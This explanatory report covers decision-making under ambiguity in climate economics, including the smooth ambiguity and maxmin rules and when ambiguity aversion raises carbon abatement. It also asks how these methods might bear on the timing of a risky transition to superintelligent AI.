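# Climate economics under ambiguity and the timing of a risky AI transition

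## Unknown probabilities and the two decisions compared

Climate economics under ambiguity studies how far to cut greenhouse-gas emissions when nobody can say with confidence how likely the possible outcomes are. Economists use *risk* to mean uncertainty with known probabilities, as in roulette, and *ambiguity* to mean uncertainty with unknown or disputed probabilities. The climate's response to carbon dioxide is mostly a case of ambiguity, because research groups working from different data publish different probabilities for the same amount of warming. Since the early 2000s, economists have added two methods for handling ambiguity to their models of climate policy. One is based on *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for options with known probabilities, other things equal, and the other is *robust control*.

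Advanced artificial intelligence poses a decision that looks similar to the one in climate policy. It may bring very large benefits but may also end in catastrophe, and expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely. Somebody will in effect choose when to go ahead. The methods of climate economics might help with that choice, or they might give answers that only make sense for the climate.

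### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published the standard demonstration that people treat risk and ambiguity differently. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion unknown to the player. The player first chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black. Most people choose red. The player then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Most people choose black or yellow, which has a known 60-in-90 chance of winning.

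Each choice seems sensible alone, but no set of probabilities fits both. Someone who bets on red over black, and who cares only about the chance of winning, must think black less likely than red. Someone who picks "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" must think black *more* likely than red, since yellow pays the same in both bets and cancels out. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice include a rule to this effect, the sure-thing principle: an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, point out that people in these experiments often stick to their choices even after someone explains the violation. With other well-known paradoxes of choice they tend to back down. (Whether they are right to stick is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

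Expected utility theory, the usual standard in economics, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. A player who follows it without knowing the mix of black and yellow balls gives a weight to each possible mix and averages over them. If the weights favor neither color, the probability of black is exactly one third, the same as red, and the player is indifferent between them. Weights tilted against black would explain the first choice but contradict the second. As Millner and colleagues put it, the guessed weights and the well-founded probabilities combine linearly into one compound distribution. The theory then treats this distribution like a lottery with published odds, so it cannot account for a preference for known odds.

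### Two rules for unknown odds

The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart by working in two stages. Call each candidate probability distribution over outcomes a *model*. The planner first computes the expected utility of a policy $a$ under every model $m$ separately, written $EU_m(a)$. Then the planner passes each of these numbers through an increasing function φ and averages the results, using subjective weights $p_m$ for how plausible each model seems:

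$$V(a)=\sum_m p_m\,\varphi\big(EU_m(a)\big)$$

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave (each further unit of expected utility adds less), a policy that does well under one model and badly under another loses value relative to a policy that does equally well under both, which is ambiguity aversion. Concavity also explains the urn choices. The chance of winning on black ranges from zero to two thirds depending on the mix, while the chance on red stays at one third, so a concave φ lowers the value of betting on black. In the second pair, it lowers the value of betting on "red or yellow", because that bet has the uncertain chance.

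When expected utilities are positive, a common choice for φ is $\varphi(x)=x^{1-\xi}/(1-\xi)$, or $\ln x$ when ξ = 1. The coefficient ξ measures relative ambiguity aversion, and ξ = 0 means ambiguity neutrality.

Under *maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in 1989, the planner picks the policy whose worst expected utility over the set of models is highest. It doesn't matter how plausible the worst model is, as long as it belongs to the set. Jensen and Traeger, in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, describe this rule as the limit that the smooth model approaches as ambiguity aversion grows without bound.

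An invented example applies both rules. Two models seem equally plausible. A bold policy has an expected utility of 90 under the first model and 40 under the second. A steady policy has 60 under both. The middle column below gives the sure level of expected utility that the planner would consider as good as the bold policy.

| Rule | Bold policy is worth | Choice (steady policy is worth 60) |
|---|---|---|
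| Expected utility (ξ = 0) | 65 | Bold |
| Smooth, ξ = 1 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Smooth, ξ = 2 | 55.4 | Steady |
| Maxmin | 40 | Steady |

Nothing about the facts changes from row to row. Only the attitude to not knowing which model is right changes.

Under the smooth rule, an ambiguity-averse planner making small changes to a policy behaves like an ordinary planner who has become more pessimistic about which model is true. Millner and colleagues show that the condition for the best policy is the ordinary one with each weight $p_m$ replaced by a weight proportional to $p_m\,\varphi'(EU_m)$. Since φ flattens as it rises, models with low expected utility gain weight. For the bold policy at ξ = 1, the second model's weight rises from one half to 9/13, or about 69%.

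Robust control starts from one reference model instead of a list of models. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who describe this as "taking a single 'approximating model' and statistically perturbing it". The planner chooses the policy that performs best against an imagined opponent who distorts the probabilities, called the "malevolent player" in *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025). The opponent incurs a penalty θ per unit of relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, so a smaller θ expresses more fear that the model is wrong.

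### The climate decision

Each year, the climate planner chooses a level of *abatement*, the reduction of greenhouse-gas emissions. The costs come now and are fairly well known. The benefit is avoided damage, most of it decades away.

Economists study this choice with *integrated assessment models*, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The best known is DICE, developed by William Nordhaus. In the basic model Jensen and Traeger describe, the world economy produces output from capital, labour and energy, and a planner divides it among consumption, investment and emission cuts. The remaining emissions add carbon to the atmosphere, the carbon warms the planet, and the warming makes the economy less productive. The planner wants the path of consumption and emissions that gives the highest welfare over the whole time horizon.

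Economists usually express the result as a price, the *social cost of carbon*, which is the present value of the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does from the year of its release onward. On the optimal path it equals the optimal carbon tax, because a planner should keep cutting emissions until avoiding one more ton would cost as much as the damage that ton would do. In this setting, the *ambiguity premium* is the part of that price due only to the planner's aversion to ambiguity.

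Most of the ambiguity that climate economists have studied concerns *climate sensitivity*, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It depends on feedbacks: warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas; melting ice exposes a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight; and thawing permafrost releases methane. Wagner and Zeckhauser's *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* describes a "likely" range that had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for over thirty-five years. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. "Likely" here means a subjective probability of about two thirds, which leaves about a one-third probability that the true value lies outside the range.

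Millner and colleagues argue against merging the published estimates into one distribution, because the estimates come from different representations of the physics, different statistical methods and different data, and are not independent of one another. The historical temperature record cannot settle which estimate is best, since the researchers already used it to produce them. Any weights would therefore be largely a matter of judgement. In their view, it is beyond dispute that carbon dioxide traps heat, and the ambiguity begins with the detailed numerical predictions.

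*Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer et al., 2024) lists the lack of a comprehensive treatment of decisions under risk and uncertainty as one of DICE's limitations. Economists who want to use DICE to study ambiguity therefore have to add it to the model.

### The AI decision

The second decision is when to release *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to choosing when to have heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger immediate chance of death, but a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years. The patient can also wait in the hope of finding a more skilful surgeon, but may die before then.

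The AI version has the same parts. The *transition risk* is the chance that the transition ends in catastrophe, which may fall as safety research proceeds. The *background hazard* is the yearly chance, until the transition happens, of losing what is at stake to other causes. Waiting a year may lower the transition risk but exposes everyone to another year of the background hazard. The transition can be attempted only once. Bostrom concedes that AI systems may instead spread gradually through the economy, and treats the single launch as a simplification that makes the structure of the problem clearer.

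The size of the background hazard depends on what one counts as at stake. Bostrom considers the interests of people now alive, for whom the hazard includes disease and ageing, which together with other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. For someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity, most of those deaths do not count, and the hazard is the far smaller yearly chance of extinction from things like engineered pandemics.

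A "model" in the AI case is one candidate set of probabilities, covering how dangerous a transition would be today, how quickly safety work reduces that danger, and how high the background hazard is. People disagree about all of these. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters whose 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme risks from AI differ by a factor of about 100. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody has yet imagined some of the relevant events, in which case even listing all the models would be impossible.

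### What the two fields have shared so far

People working on AI have good reason to look to climate economics for methods. Climate economists have spent two decades on a problem in which the odds are disputed, mistakes are hard or impossible to undo, and the consequences last for centuries. They have also turned ideas about ambiguity into numbers, which few other fields have done for a decision of this size.

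Work on AI has already borrowed from climate economics and policy. *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model of AI automation that links computing power and automation to economic growth, as DICE links emissions to damage. Wiener and Rowell's *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025) and Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* both draw lessons from climate policy. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) suggests ways to adapt economists' tools to extinction risk, with superintelligence as one of its two cases.

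But the decisions differ in ways that could matter. A planner can choose any amount of abatement and revise it next year, whereas the AI transition, in the simple picture, happens once. In the climate case, more caution clearly means lower emissions. In the AI case, both going ahead and holding back expose people to danger of unknown size, so it is unclear at the outset which a cautious planner should prefer. A finding such as "ambiguity aversion raises the carbon price" might therefore come from the decision rule, in which case it would carry over to any problem with unknown odds. Or it might come from some feature of the climate, such as the way damage grows with temperature, in which case we could not infer anything about AI from it.

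As of October 2026, seven searches of arXiv and the wider web found no study that applies ambiguity aversion or robust control to the date of an AI transition, though one may exist. The best timing for a transition has had little attention in general. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observed that researchers had worked a lot on predicting when advanced AI would arrive and apparently much less on which arrival date would be best.

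Koh and Sanguanmoo come nearest. In their model, a regulator oversees a developer who learns privately, as research advances, whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how fast, so it judges each scheme of taxes and subsidies by the payoff under the worst possible learning process. The best scheme is a simple one, with a fixed fee to take part, no further tax on research up to a set level, and a hard stop at that level. Without the stop, a long stretch without bad news could keep the developer just hopeful enough to continue when the regulator, with the same belief, would quit. If the regulator also learns, the stop can move with its beliefs.

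This analysis also applies worst-case reasoning to AI, but to a different unknown. The regulator and developer start from the same probability that the technology is harmful, so there is no ambiguity between them about the odds of catastrophe. Research stops at a certain level, and the analysis includes no timeline and no background hazard that accumulates in the meantime.

Other economic work on AI risk treats uncertainty differently. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) let developers and the regulator hold different beliefs about the risks. They recommend a choice between immediate release and a controlled trial that ends in release or withdrawal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption a planner would give up to avoid extinction under several specified paths of risk. On one path, the risk of extinction seems almost negligible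 even in the long run, yet the planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption.

One variant in Bostrom's paper treats the transition risk as unknown, and it shows the gap most clearly. The risk when the system first becomes available could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, and safety tests gradually give some information about which value is correct. The seven values average 50%, a figure calculated here rather than given by Bostrom. Without the tests, a planner who maximises expected utility would value an immediate launch exactly as if the risk were known to be 50%, while a planner with a concave φ would value it less. Whether the second planner would launch later or sooner depends on how the same φ affects the value of waiting.

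## When ambiguity aversion raises abatement and when it lowers it

A planner who dislikes ambiguity gives extra weight to the models with the lowest expected utility. This leads the planner to cut emissions more only if abatement also helps most in those models, and whether it does depends on what the planner is unsure about.

### How the weights change

By the chain rule, a small increase in abatement $a$ changes the smooth model's value, $V(a)=\sum_m p_m\,\varphi(EU_m(a))$, by

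$$V'(a)=\sum_m p_m\,\varphi'\big(EU_m(a)\big)\,EU_m'(a)$$

Here $EU_m'(a)$ is the amount that a little more abatement adds to expected utility if model $m$ is right. It is positive in models where the planner should cut more and negative in models where the planner has already cut too much. At the best level of abatement, $a^*$, the whole sum is zero. Dividing it by $\sum_n p_n\,\varphi'(EU_n(a^*))$, so that the weights add up to one, gives

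$$\sum_m \hat p_m\,EU_m'(a^*)=0,\qquad \hat p_m=\frac{p_m\,\varphi'(EU_m(a^*))}{\sum_n p_n\,\varphi'(EU_n(a^*))}$$

An ambiguity-averse planner acts like an ordinary planner who uses the adjusted, more pessimistic weights $\hat p_m$. Millner and colleagues cite Gollier and Gierlinger (2008), who show that if we divide a more averse planner's weights by a less averse planner's, the ratio is highest for the worst model and falls steadily from there to the best.

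The equation also implies a limit on the effect (this report's inference). The adjusted weights are positive and add up to one, so the solution always lies between the lowest and highest levels of abatement that would be best under any single model. However strong the aversion, it can't raise abatement above the level that would be best if the most demanding model were certainly true.

It's harder to say which way abatement moves, partly because the adjusted weights themselves depend on how much the planner abates.

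### The condition for more abatement

Millner and colleagues' Proposition 2 covers problems in which expected utility is concave in abatement under every model, meaning that each further cut in emissions adds less expected utility than the one before. If the gain from a further unit of abatement is always larger under models with lower expected utility, the models are *anti-comonotonic*, and any increase in ambiguity aversion raises the best level of abatement. If the gain is always larger under models with higher expected utility, the models are *comonotonic*, and more ambiguity aversion lowers the best level.

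The published proof uses a lemma about log-supermodular functions, but a shorter argument, adapted here, gives the idea. Start from a planner at her best level of abatement, $a_0$, and make her more ambiguity averse. This multiplies each of her old weights by some factor $r_m$ (apart from a common rescaling), and the factor is larger for models with lower expected utility. Under the old weights the gains $EU_m'(a_0)$ sum to zero, so unless they are all zero, some are positive and some are negative. In the anti-comonotonic case, the positive ones belong to the models with low expected utility and therefore large factors. Pick a number $r^*$ that lies between the factors of the models with positive gains and those of the models with negative gains. Every positive gain then has a factor of at least $r^*$ and every negative gain a factor of at most $r^*$, so

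$$\sum_m \hat p_m\,r_m\,EU_m'(a_0)\;\ge\; r^*\sum_m \hat p_m\,EU_m'(a_0)=0$$

At $a_0$, then, the marginal value of abatement to the more averse planner is zero or positive. Because $V$ is concave, its single peak is at or above $a_0$. In the comonotonic case the inequality reverses, so the peak is at or below $a_0$.

Ambiguity aversion moves policy toward a smaller spread of expected utilities across models. If abatement helps most in the models with the lowest expected utility, cutting emissions further narrows the spread, so an ambiguity-averse planner abates more than an ambiguity-neutral one. The planner abates less if those models gain least from abatement, because further cuts then widen the spread. The same test applies to any policy with unknown odds, including the date of an AI transition.

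The working-paper version of *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2010) connects the condition to consumption. A model that puts a lot of probability on high climate sensitivity also puts a lot on low future consumption, so its expected utility is low. If abatement pays off most when consumption is low, such a model also has a high gain from abatement, so expected utility and the gain are anti-comonotonic across models. If abatement pays off least when consumption is low, they are comonotonic.

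### A climate that may or may not respond

Millner and colleagues illustrate the proposition with two models. In one, the climate is insensitive to emissions, so abatement is a pure cost. In the other, the climate is sensitive and ends up in either a severe or a mild state, and abatement raises the chance of the mild one.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let $a$ be the share of emissions that the planner cuts. Utility is 100 before any damage or abatement, and abatement costs $40a^2$. If the climate is sensitive, the severe state costs 90 and the mild one 10, and the chance of the mild state is $1-(1-a)^2$, so that early cuts help most. The two expected utilities are

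$$EU_1=100-40a^2,\qquad EU_2=10-40a^2+80\big[1-(1-a)^2\big]$$

The second is always lower, since even the mild state costs something. Each extra cut also raises it by $160(1-a)$ more than it raises the first. The models are therefore anti-comonotonic, and the proposition applies. The table gives the best policy for different attitudes to ambiguity, with equal weights on the two models.

| Attitude | Adjusted weight on "sensitive" | Best abatement | Expected utility if insensitive | Expected utility if sensitive | Gap |
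|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (ξ = 0) | 50% | 50.0% | 90.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| ξ = 1 | 59% | 54.1% | 88.3 | 61.4 | 26.8 |
| ξ = 2 | 66% | 57.0% | 87.0 | 62.2 | 24.8 |
| ξ = 10 | 94% | 65.2% | 83.0 | 63.3 | 19.7 |
| Maxmin | 100% | 66.7% | 82.2 | 63.3 | 18.9 |

Abatement works here like insurance. The maxmin planner gives up 7.8 units of utility if the climate is insensitive in order to gain 3.3 units if it is sensitive. An ordinary planner who thinks the two cases equally likely would reject that trade.

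The weights also depend on the policy. At 50% abatement, the planner with ξ = 1 would put a weight of 60% on the sensitive model, and with that weight would choose 54.5% abatement. But the extra abatement narrows the gap between the models, which lowers the weight to 59% and the chosen abatement to 54.1%.

### When the curves cross

Proposition 2 gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. If a set of models is neither comonotonic nor anti-comonotonic, the proposition gives no answer, and abatement could move either way. Millner and colleagues note that their condition, if it must hold at every level of abatement, rules out any crossing between the models' expected-utility curves, which they call a strong restriction. (The proof needs the ordering only at $a_0$, so a crossing somewhere far from the current policy does no harm.)

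Adding a third model to the example is enough to produce a crossing. In this model it is already too late, and the climate does damage of 50 whatever anyone does now, so $EU_3=50-40a^2$. If each model has a weight of one third, the neutral planner now cuts 40% of emissions. The expected utilities are then 93.6 if the climate is insensitive, 54.8 if it is sensitive and 43.6 if it is too late, so the worst model is now one in which abatement achieves nothing.

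A planner with ξ = 1 abates 41.0%, slightly more than the neutral planner. Abatement falls to 40.4% with ξ = 2, 33.9% with ξ = 10, and 29.3% under maxmin. Mild aversion mostly takes weight away from the comfortable model, and some of that weight goes to the sensitive model, where abatement works. Strong aversion also moves weight from the sensitive model to the hopeless one, where abatement only costs money. The maxmin planner stops at 29.3% because the curves for these two models cross there. Below that level the sensitive model is the worst case, so more abatement helps, while above it the worst case is the hopeless model. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on how averse the planner is. I don't know of a reason to expect real sets of climate models to avoid this pattern in general.

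Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, give a weaker condition that allows some crossing. They study a catastrophe whose probability falls with abatement, and they measure disagreement about that probability by its variance across models. The variance falls with abatement exactly when, on average, abatement cuts the probability more in the more pessimistic models. They conclude that an ambiguity-averse planner then abates more than an ordinary one, provided that absolute ambiguity aversion does not rise with expected utility.

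Berger and colleagues' variance test is easier to apply than Proposition 2, because it needs one number at each level of abatement instead of a complete ranking. But it seems to need a further limit. In the three-model example, the variance of expected utility is falling at 40% abatement, so the test predicts that ambiguity aversion raises abatement. This is correct for mild aversion but wrong for strong aversion. A check made for this report shows that the same reversal can occur in Berger and colleagues' set-up if one of three models has a high, fixed chance of catastrophe. The test is reliable with two models, or with any number if aversion is mild.

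Berger and colleagues also draw on interviews in which Zickfeld and colleagues asked 12 leading climate scientists about a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northward. For 2°C of warming between 2000 and 2100, four of the scientists put the chance of causing a collapse at 5% or more. For 6°C, two put it at 90%, while three saw no chance of collapse at any level of warming. Disagreement therefore grows with temperature, so abatement reduces it, as the argument for stronger climate policy requires.

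This pattern comes partly from the method. Berger and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers and set the probability of catastrophe to zero at zero warming, so the curves have to converge there. The assumption is reasonable for this catastrophe, and the raw answers spread out with warming even without it. But it leaves out the possibility in the too-late model that past emissions have already made a collapse inevitable.

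### Paying now to protect the future

So far we have assumed that the costs and benefits of abatement arrive together. In reality the planner pays today for a later benefit, which adds a second effect. Jensen and Traeger report that Lange and Treich (2008) could not say in general whether ambiguity raises or lowers the best level of abatement, even in a very simple model of this kind with two periods and a stock of emissions that builds up linearly.

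The algebra suggests why the sign is so hard to pin down. In a two-period version of the smooth model, the planner values the future at its *certainty equivalent*, $CE=\varphi^{-1}\big(\sum_m p_m\varphi(EU_m)\big)$, the sure level of expected utility that would be just as good as the ambiguous one. Differentiating this expression gives the future benefit of a little more abatement today (derived here, before discounting):

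$$\frac{\sum_m p_m\,\varphi'(EU_m)}{\varphi'(CE)}\;\times\;\sum_m \hat p_m\,EU_m'(a)$$

The second factor contains the adjusted weights from before. Jensen and Traeger call the corresponding term in their formula for the social cost of carbon "ambiguity pessimism". The first factor is new and corresponds to what they call "ambiguity prudence". It resembles precautionary saving, where people save more because their future income is uncertain.

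Prudence can raise or lower the benefit of abatement. The first factor is above one if absolute ambiguity aversion, $-\varphi''/\varphi'$, falls as expected utility rises, equal to one if it stays constant, and below one if it increases. Suppose two equally plausible models give future expected utilities of 90 and 60, abatement helps only under the second, and φ is the logarithm. Prudence then raises the benefit of abatement by about 2%, and the shift in weights raises it by 20%.

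Berger and colleagues work out which case applies under standard assumptions, where the planner has constant relative aversion to risk and a higher constant relative aversion to model uncertainty. Absolute ambiguity aversion then falls with expected utility only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below one. At one, prudence has no effect, and above one it works against abatement. Millner and colleagues set this coefficient to 2 in their main simulations, a value they attribute to Nordhaus and Weitzman among others. So with ordinary preferences, prudence and pessimism can have opposite effects on abatement even when the models are anti-comonotonic.

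Berger and colleagues find that, for the Atlantic circulation, the way disagreement shrinks with abatement matters far more than prudence. They study only one catastrophe and one group of experts, but the invented numbers above give a similar ranking. So prudence is probably a modest correction where the models line up clearly. It matters more where the pessimism effect is small or of uncertain sign.

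### Not knowing what abatement costs

In the examples so far, the planner knew the cost of abatement. Suppose instead that the planner knows the climate is sensitive, as in the second model of the two-model example, but doesn't know whether abatement costs $20a^2$ or $60a^2$. If abatement is expensive, expected utility and the gain from more abatement are both lower. The models are therefore comonotonic, and ambiguity aversion now lowers abatement. With equal weights, the neutral planner cuts 66.7% of emissions, a planner with ξ = 2 cuts 64.0%, and the maxmin planner cuts 57.1%.

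Economists have begun to put the different sources of ambiguity into one model. *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (2023) covers climate sensitivity, damages and "green" technological change. Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang use the smooth rule to compare aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity, damages and the cost-effectiveness of abatement. Without ambiguity, the best policy in their model cuts emissions by 51.49% relative to business as usual, at a cost of 0.80% of output, and leaves climate damage of 1.46%, according to the publisher's notice of their paper, KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025).

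| Source of ambiguity the planner is averse to | Best emission cut | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.49% | – |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% | +5.44 |
| Economic damage | 54.11% | +2.62 |
| Abatement cost | 48.79% | −2.70 |

For climate sensitivity and abatement cost, these figures use an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 10. According to KeAi, the effect is stronger when two sources of ambiguity reinforce each other, as climate sensitivity and damage can, and weaker when they oppose each other, as damage and abatement cost can. Abatement can also fall sharply or vanish if the planner believes that others have overstated climate change or its damage, but this result comes from the planner's beliefs, and a planner with no aversion to ambiguity could reach it too.

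Millner and colleagues expected ambiguity about climate damages to matter far more than ambiguity about abatement costs. They accept that ambiguity about the climate and its damage is greatest when abatement is low, and that ambiguity about technology is greatest when abatement is high. But the highest estimate they cite for the cost of holding carbon dioxide to 450 parts per million is about 10% of global GDP in present-value terms. They compare this to one year of a recession twice as bad as the one that had recently hit the United States, and consider it trivial next to the lasting catastrophe that might follow if climate sensitivity exceeded 6°C. On this view, cost ambiguity has little effect on expected welfare, so the anti-comonotonic case is a fair approximation to the climate problem and ambiguity aversion supports stronger abatement.

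Liu and colleagues' figures support the direction of this claim but don't justify stating it so confidently. If the three changes added up, the planner would cut about 5.4 points more than without ambiguity. But aversion to cost ambiguity has about half the effect of aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity, and it slightly more than cancels the effect of damage ambiguity. The figures are illustrative, so this result could partly reflect how much disagreement the economists assumed about each quantity. Still, the figures show that cost ambiguity need not be negligible.

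The argument also depends heavily on how much damage high temperatures would do. Under the standard damage function in DICE, 5°C of warming costs 6.5% of GDP, and the same formula gives about 9% for 6°C (calculated here). That is no larger than the high-end cost of abatement, and most of the damage would come much later. Under Martin Weitzman's steeper function, 5°C costs 25% of GDP, which makes the argument look much stronger. Millner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on the consequences of such warming, and that climate sensitivity is the only one of the three uncertainties with credible probability estimates. The claim that damage ambiguity dominates is therefore an informed judgement about two quantities that nobody has measured well.

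How much the planner already abates matters too. A simple calculation, made here, separates this from the size of the two uncertainties. Let $D$ be the damage without any abatement and $C$ the uncertain part of the cost of cutting all emissions, both in units of utility. If each scales in proportion, the uncertain loss is $(1-a)D+aC$. Write $s_D$ and $s_C$ for the standard deviations of $D$ and $C$ across models. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the loss is smallest at

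$$a=\frac{s_D^2}{s_D^2+s_C^2}$$

Mild ambiguity aversion moves abatement toward this point, raising it if it starts below and lowering it if it starts above, much as a cautious investor divides money between two risky assets. If models disagree five times as much about damage as about cost, the point is at 96% abatement, so aversion favors deeper cuts from almost any starting level. The point is at 80% if they disagree twice as much about damage, and at 50% if they disagree equally about both.

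The point depends on how damage and abatement cost are correlated. When there is twice as much disagreement about damage as about cost, the point is 80% with no correlation. It rises to 100% with a correlation of 0.5, where severe damage tends to go with expensive abatement, and falls to 71% with a correlation of −0.5.

Millner and colleagues are therefore probably right that ambiguity aversion raises abatement in a world that has hardly begun to cut emissions, even if damage is only moderately more uncertain than cost. The case gets weaker as policy approaches net zero, because the last cuts remove little of the ambiguity about damage and may depend on technologies whose cost nobody knows. Millner and colleagues limit their claim to "a reasonable range of abatement policies", and their simulations in DICE include ambiguity only about climate sensitivity, so they don't test whether ambiguity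 about cost would offset the effect.

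## How large the effect is and why estimates disagree

When the planner is unsure only about climate sensitivity, economists who use the smooth rule mostly find that ambiguity aversion supports more abatement, but they disagree about how much. In one exercise, ambiguity aversion more than doubles the gain from a climate policy. In another, it adds a few dollars to the carbon price. The two exercises measure different things, and they also make different assumptions about how fast damage rises with temperature and what later planners can do about the damage.

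### What a fixed policy is worth

Millner and colleagues gave equal weights to 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity and ran two emissions paths through DICE. One path is business as usual. The other is designed to hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at 560 parts per million, twice its pre-industrial level. For each path, they found the constant consumption per person that would be as good as that path, and used these figures to express the gain from the second path as a percentage of consumption.

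Millner and colleagues set the degree of ambiguity aversion, ξ, at 10 in their main case. They relied on Gollier and Gierlinger, who had fitted the smooth model to laboratory choices and found values between 5 and 10 plausible.

With the standard DICE damage function, moving ξ from 0 to 10 hardly changes the gain. With Weitzman's steeper function and a utility discount rate of 0.1% a year, the same change raises the gain from about 20% to about 45%. Business as usual is therefore worth at least 17% less to the ambiguity-averse planner than to one with ξ = 0 (calculated here from the two gains).

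The two damage functions give nearly the same damages up to about 3°C of warming, so the difference must come from the hot tails of the distributions. At 6°C, output falls by about 9% under the DICE function and by nearly half under Weitzman's (calculated here from the published coefficients). The 20 distributions differ most in how much probability they give to such temperatures. Under Weitzman's function, this leads to large differences in future consumption, which the utility function magnifies further because losses hurt more when people are poor. As ξ grows very large, the worst distribution dominates the calculation and the gain levels off.

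A formula for the discount rate gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose consumption grows at an uncertain rate with mean μ. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of growth within a model and $\sigma_0^2$ the variance of mean growth across models. Traeger and, separately, Gollier and Gierlinger derived the rate at which an ambiguity-averse planner should discount future consumption:

$$\rho=\delta+\eta\mu-\frac{\eta^2}{2}(\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2)-\xi\,|1-\eta^2|\,\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}$$

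Here δ is the utility discount rate and η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The last term comes from ambiguity aversion and lowers the discount rate, which makes distant damage count for more. In the runs with DICE damages, the variances are less than a millionth of mean growth. If μ is 2%, η is 2 and ξ is 10, the ambiguity term takes less than 0.00003 percentage points off the discount rate, while the growth term $\eta\mu$ adds 4 points (calculated here). With Weitzman's function, the spread in growth relative to its mean is 10 to 100 times larger in the twenty-second century. The formula assumes normally distributed growth, so Millner and colleagues use it only as a qualitative guide.

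None of this shows how much the planner should abate. Millner and colleagues kept both paths fixed because optimising would have been too hard. Even a simplified treatment of learning about 20 distributions would need 59 variables just to track the planner's beliefs. The gain from a fixed policy can grow greatly while the best policy barely changes. In the two-model example of the previous section, a 50% cut in emissions is worth a 36% gain to the neutral planner and a 132% gain to a planner with ξ = 1, but the best cut rises only from 50% to 54%. Most of the extra gain comes from the early cuts, which both planners would make anyway.

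### What an optimising planner would pay

Jensen and Traeger compute the optimal policy in a version of DICE where the planner chooses consumption and abatement every year. She starts with a normal distribution for climate sensitivity (mean 3°C, variance 3) and updates it by Bayes' rule as she observes temperatures. She anticipates this learning and knows that future planners will act on what they learn.

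In their formula for the social cost of carbon, ambiguity aversion adds two factors for every year between the emission and the damage. In simplified notation,

$$SCC=\frac{1}{u'(c_0)}\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t\ge 1}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{t}R_j\,P_j\Big)\,u'_t(c_t)\,D_t\right]$$

where $D_t$ is the output lost in year $t$ because of one more ton today, and $u'_t(c_t)$ is the discounted value of a little more consumption in that year. Write $V$ for expected welfare from the next year onward at a given climate sensitivity, and $CE$ for its certainty equivalent. The factors are

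$$P=\frac{\varphi'(V)}{\mathbb E[\varphi'(V)]},\qquad R=\frac{\mathbb E[\varphi'(V)]}{\varphi'(CE)}$$

The pessimism term $P$ shifts weight to the cases with low welfare, and the prudence term $R$ scales the total up or down, as in the earlier two-period formula. Welfare tends to be low when climate sensitivity is high, which is also when an extra ton does more damage, so pessimism raises the carbon price.

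According to a footnote in the draft, absolute ambiguity aversion always falls with welfare under the preferences used in the paper, so prudence would favour a higher price. This seems to be wrong when η is above one. Utility is then negative, and with the form of φ that Millner and colleagues use for negative utility, absolute aversion rises with welfare, so $R$ is at most one (this report's own check). That agrees with Berger and colleagues' result in the previous section, and it would help keep the total effect small. The draft is marked preliminary and refers to a placeholder, "Appendix XX", for the derivation of both terms.

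The effect is small. As ξ rises from 0 to 80, the carbon price for 2015 increases by less than $4 per ton of carbon, or about $1.10 per ton of carbon dioxide. The rise is roughly linear, so at ξ = 10 it would be around 50 cents per ton of carbon. In conference slides from August 2022, Jensen and Traeger put the effect on the optimal path at between under 1% and 8%, with ξ as high as 100. *Optimally climate sensitive policy*, an earlier version of their work presented from Berkeley, had already reported that neither ambiguity nor anticipated learning changes the best policy.

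Jensen and Traeger apply ambiguity aversion to more of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity than Millner and colleagues do. In Millner and colleagues' analysis, each of the 20 published distributions already covers a range of sensitivities, and φ applies only to the differences between their averages. Jensen and Traeger treat every possible sensitivity as a separate model, so φ applies to the whole range. But their normal distribution has thin tails, with only about 4% of the probability above 6°C and another 4% below zero, where carbon dioxide would cool the planet (both calculated here). They acknowledge that fat tails might increase the premium.

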